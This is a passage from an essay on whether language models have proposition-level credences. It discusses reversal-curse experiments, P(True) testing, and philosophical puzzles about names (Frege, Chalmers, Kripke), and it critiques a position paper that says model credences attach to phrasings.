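| Llama 3 8B, name first | 94.4 | 2.7 | 71.8 | 78.3 |
| Mistral 7B, name first | 91.5 | 0.6 | 74.7 | 75.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, description first | 4.9 | 86.1 | 28.1 | 31.4 |
| Mistral 7B, description first | 5.8 | 94.2 | 24.2 | 22.3 |

After name-first training, the models almost never produced the name from the description, yet they picked it out of four names about three quarters of the time. This looks like poor recall of a fact that the models have. More strangely, after description-first training, the models could produce the name when there were no options, but did little or no better than guessing when the name was one of the options.

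Lin and colleagues attribute this to the models' tendency to start from names. When they had four models write down a relevant fact before choosing, the fact began with a name in 70% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the question. Starting from a name doesn't help if the model learned only to get from the description to the name. A version of Llama 2 had learned that Uriah Hawthorne composed "Abyssal Melodies". Given four names to choose from, it wrote that Xavier Pendleton had composed the work and chose him. Association between the words of a training sentence can't explain the whole pattern, because the name and the description appear together equally often in both training orders.

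Both studies made models choose among options, which shows how a model ranks them but not whether it would accept a claim on its own. For that, one has to state the claim in full and read P(True). Here are two patterns that such a test could find (the numbers are invented):

| Question or statement | Poor recall | Split confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Who is Tom Cruise's mother?", class probability of the right answer | 0.95 | 0.95 |
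| "Who is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son?", class probability of the right answer | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| "Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother", P(True) | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| "Tom Cruise is Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son", P(True) | 0.91 | 0.30 |

In the first pattern, the model could have a single credence of a little over 0.9. The class probability of 0.05 would then reflect a failure to find the name, which makes it a bad measure of that credence but not evidence that the credence is missing. People also find it harder to recall things backwards, such as the alphabet, though Berglund and colleagues know of no human effect as stark as the one in their experiment. The second pattern would count against a proposition-level credence, because the model accepts a claim in one form and rejects it in the other.

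There is some reason to expect the first pattern. Both statements contain both names, so the model can start from Tom Cruise and look up his mother whichever name comes first. But the description-first results are a reason not to assume that it will. A proper test would also include several paraphrases in each direction, and false statements with the same names to check that the model isn't just agreeing with everything.

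### Two names for one thing

Reversal changes a sentence's direction but keeps its names. If we instead replace a name with another name for the same object, it is less clear that confidence should stay the same. The philosopher Gottlob Frege raised this problem in 1892. "Hesperus" and "Phosphorus" are old names for the evening star and the morning star, both of which are Venus. "Hesperus is Hesperus" is trivial, while "Hesperus is Phosphorus" was a discovery, even though both sentences are about Venus being identical to itself.

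Philosophers disagree about whether the two sentences express the same proposition. According to referentialism, the object and property that a belief is about determine its proposition, so replacing one name for the object with another doesn't change the proposition. The alternative is to distinguish propositions by mode of presentation, the way a person thinks of the object.

In *Probability and Propositions*, David Chalmers argues against referentialism from the role credences must play. In one case, Utterson has a credence of 0.1 that Dr Jekyll has schizophrenia, which would rise to 0.9 if he learned that Jekyll had a certain property Q. He then observes that Mr Hyde has Q, without knowing that Hyde and Jekyll are the same man. According to referentialism, "Hyde has Q" and "Jekyll has Q" express the same proposition, so Utterson has learned that Jekyll has Q and should raise his credence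 about Jekyll to 0.9. That seems wrong, because nothing he saw gives him information about Jekyll.

A second case concerns evidence for an identity. In the 1980s, someone calling herself Wanda Tinasky wrote letters to newspapers in northern California. Chalmers supposes that the literary scholar Don Foster had narrowed the author down to the novelist Thomas Pynchon or the poet Tom Hawkins, with a credence of 0.5 in each. Foster then found similarities between the letters and Hawkins's writing that had a probability of 0.99 if Hawkins was the author and 0.01 if he wasn't. Bayes' theorem gives

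$$\frac{0.99 \times 0.5}{0.99 \times 0.5 + 0.01 \times 0.5} = 0.99.$$

This reasoning is ordinary. But if Hawkins did write the letters, then on the referentialist view "Tinasky is Hawkins" expresses the same proposition as "Tinasky is Tinasky". Foster was certain of that proposition from the start, so evidence could not raise his credence in it.

A referentialist could give up Bayesian reasoning, but Chalmers considers this the worst reply because his argument needs only the least controversial part of that reasoning. A referentialist could also say that the theory describes ideal reasoners. It already requires a credence of 1 in every logical truth, however complicated, and real people fall short of that too. Referentialists can also relate each credence to a way of thinking about the proposition, or attach credences to something other than propositions. These last two replies keep referentialism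 about propositions but let a credence depend on the name, as Chalmers says it can. Someone measuring a model's credence therefore has to state which name it goes with, whether they accept Chalmers's view or one of these two replies.

### How far two names can pull confidence apart

One can test a model for consistency across names without settling this dispute. Suppose it has a credence in "Mark Twain was born in Missouri" and another in "Samuel Clemens was born in Missouri". If Twain is Clemens, the two claims are true or false together. They can come apart only if Twain isn't Clemens, so coherent credences satisfy

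$$\bigl|P(A \text{ has } F) - P(B \text{ has } F)\bigr| \le 1 - P(A \text{ is } B).$$

If a model gives 0.95 to the claim about Twain and 0.40 to the one about Clemens, the difference is 0.55. That is allowed if its credence that they are the same man is 0.30, since the limit is then 0.70. If that credence is 0.99, the limit is 0.01, and the difference is incoherent on any view. A test of aliases should therefore include a question about whether the two names refer to the same thing. Otherwise the test can't distinguish a model that hasn't learned this from one that has learned it but fails to use it.

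The same issue affects grouping by meaning. The capital of Kazakhstan was called Nur-Sultan from 2019 to 2022, and Astana before and after. Suppose a model answers "Astana" with probability 0.55, "Nur-Sultan" with 0.35 and "Almaty" with 0.10 (again invented). A judge with information about the renaming merges the first two answers, which puts 0.90 on one city and gives a semantic entropy of 0.47 bits. A judge without that information counts them as different answers and gets 1.34 bits. Merging them is right if the proposition is about the city, but not if the proposition is that the capital's present name is Astana. Merging can also credit the answering model with a connection between the names that only the judge has made.

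In 1979, the philosopher Saul Kripke posed a puzzle about belief across languages. Pierre grows up in France, hears about a splendid city called Londres, and sincerely agrees that "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to an ugly part of London and learns English from his neighbours. He comes to believe that London is not pretty, but keeps his old opinion of Londres because he doesn't realize that it is the city he lives in. If we translate what he accepts, he believes both that London is pretty and that it isn't. Yet he has made no mistake in logic, and he couldn't discover the conflict by reflection alone.

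A model that gives different probabilities to an English claim and its French translation could be in Pierre's position. That would excuse the difference only if the two sentences use different names or words that the model hasn't connected. The excuse works better for "London" and "Londres" than for "Canberra", which is the same in both languages. If the model translates the whole sentence correctly when asked but still accepts it only in English, it has the connection and doesn't use it.

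Reversal is the harder case for anyone who wants to credit models with credences, because the names don't change. Pierre lacks a piece of information about the world, whereas someone who understands both "is the mother of" and "is the son of" needs no further information to get from one claim to the other. This weakens the reply that the two relations present the facts in different ways and so belong to different propositions. Zhu and colleagues' results suggest that models can learn how such relations are connected, and GPT-3 could reverse almost any fact it had just read.

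### Whether credences attach to phrasings

*Semantic Bayesian World Models* (Soru, 2026), a position paper, goes further and proposes storing knowledge as a network of propositions with stable identifiers and explicit probabilities, so that a report in Portuguese and a report in German would update the same belief. Soru argues that as long as a model's knowledge consists of statistical associations between strings, "credences attach to phrasings rather than propositions". The paper offers arguments for this but no measurements of its own. Soru also claims, more broadly, that language models need such a framework to reach superhuman intelligence. He says a pure language model would refute this if its credences stayed coherent under paraphrase and translation and it combined them across all the cases that a claim covers.

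Some of the evidence fits Soru's description. In Li and colleagues' tests, a model's probabilities shifted between equivalent statements, and the reversal experiments show knowledge that is available in one direction only. But "phrasings" is too narrow. GPT-3 answered 96.7% of the description-first questions in wordings it had never seen, which it couldn't have done if its knowledge had been tied to particular sentences in its training data. Most base models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study were also calibrated whether they answered in a phrase or in a varied sentence. Success seems to depend more on which name or description the prompt supplies, and on whether training has taught the model to get from that name or description to the answer.

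Soru's condition for refutation is also too strict about names. Pierre would fail the translation test, and Utterson would give different credences to the same claim about Jekyll and about Hyde, although neither attaches his credences to phrasings. A fairer condition would allow a model's confidence to differ between two names while the model is unsure that they name the same thing, but would require it to stay the same when only the order of the names changes.
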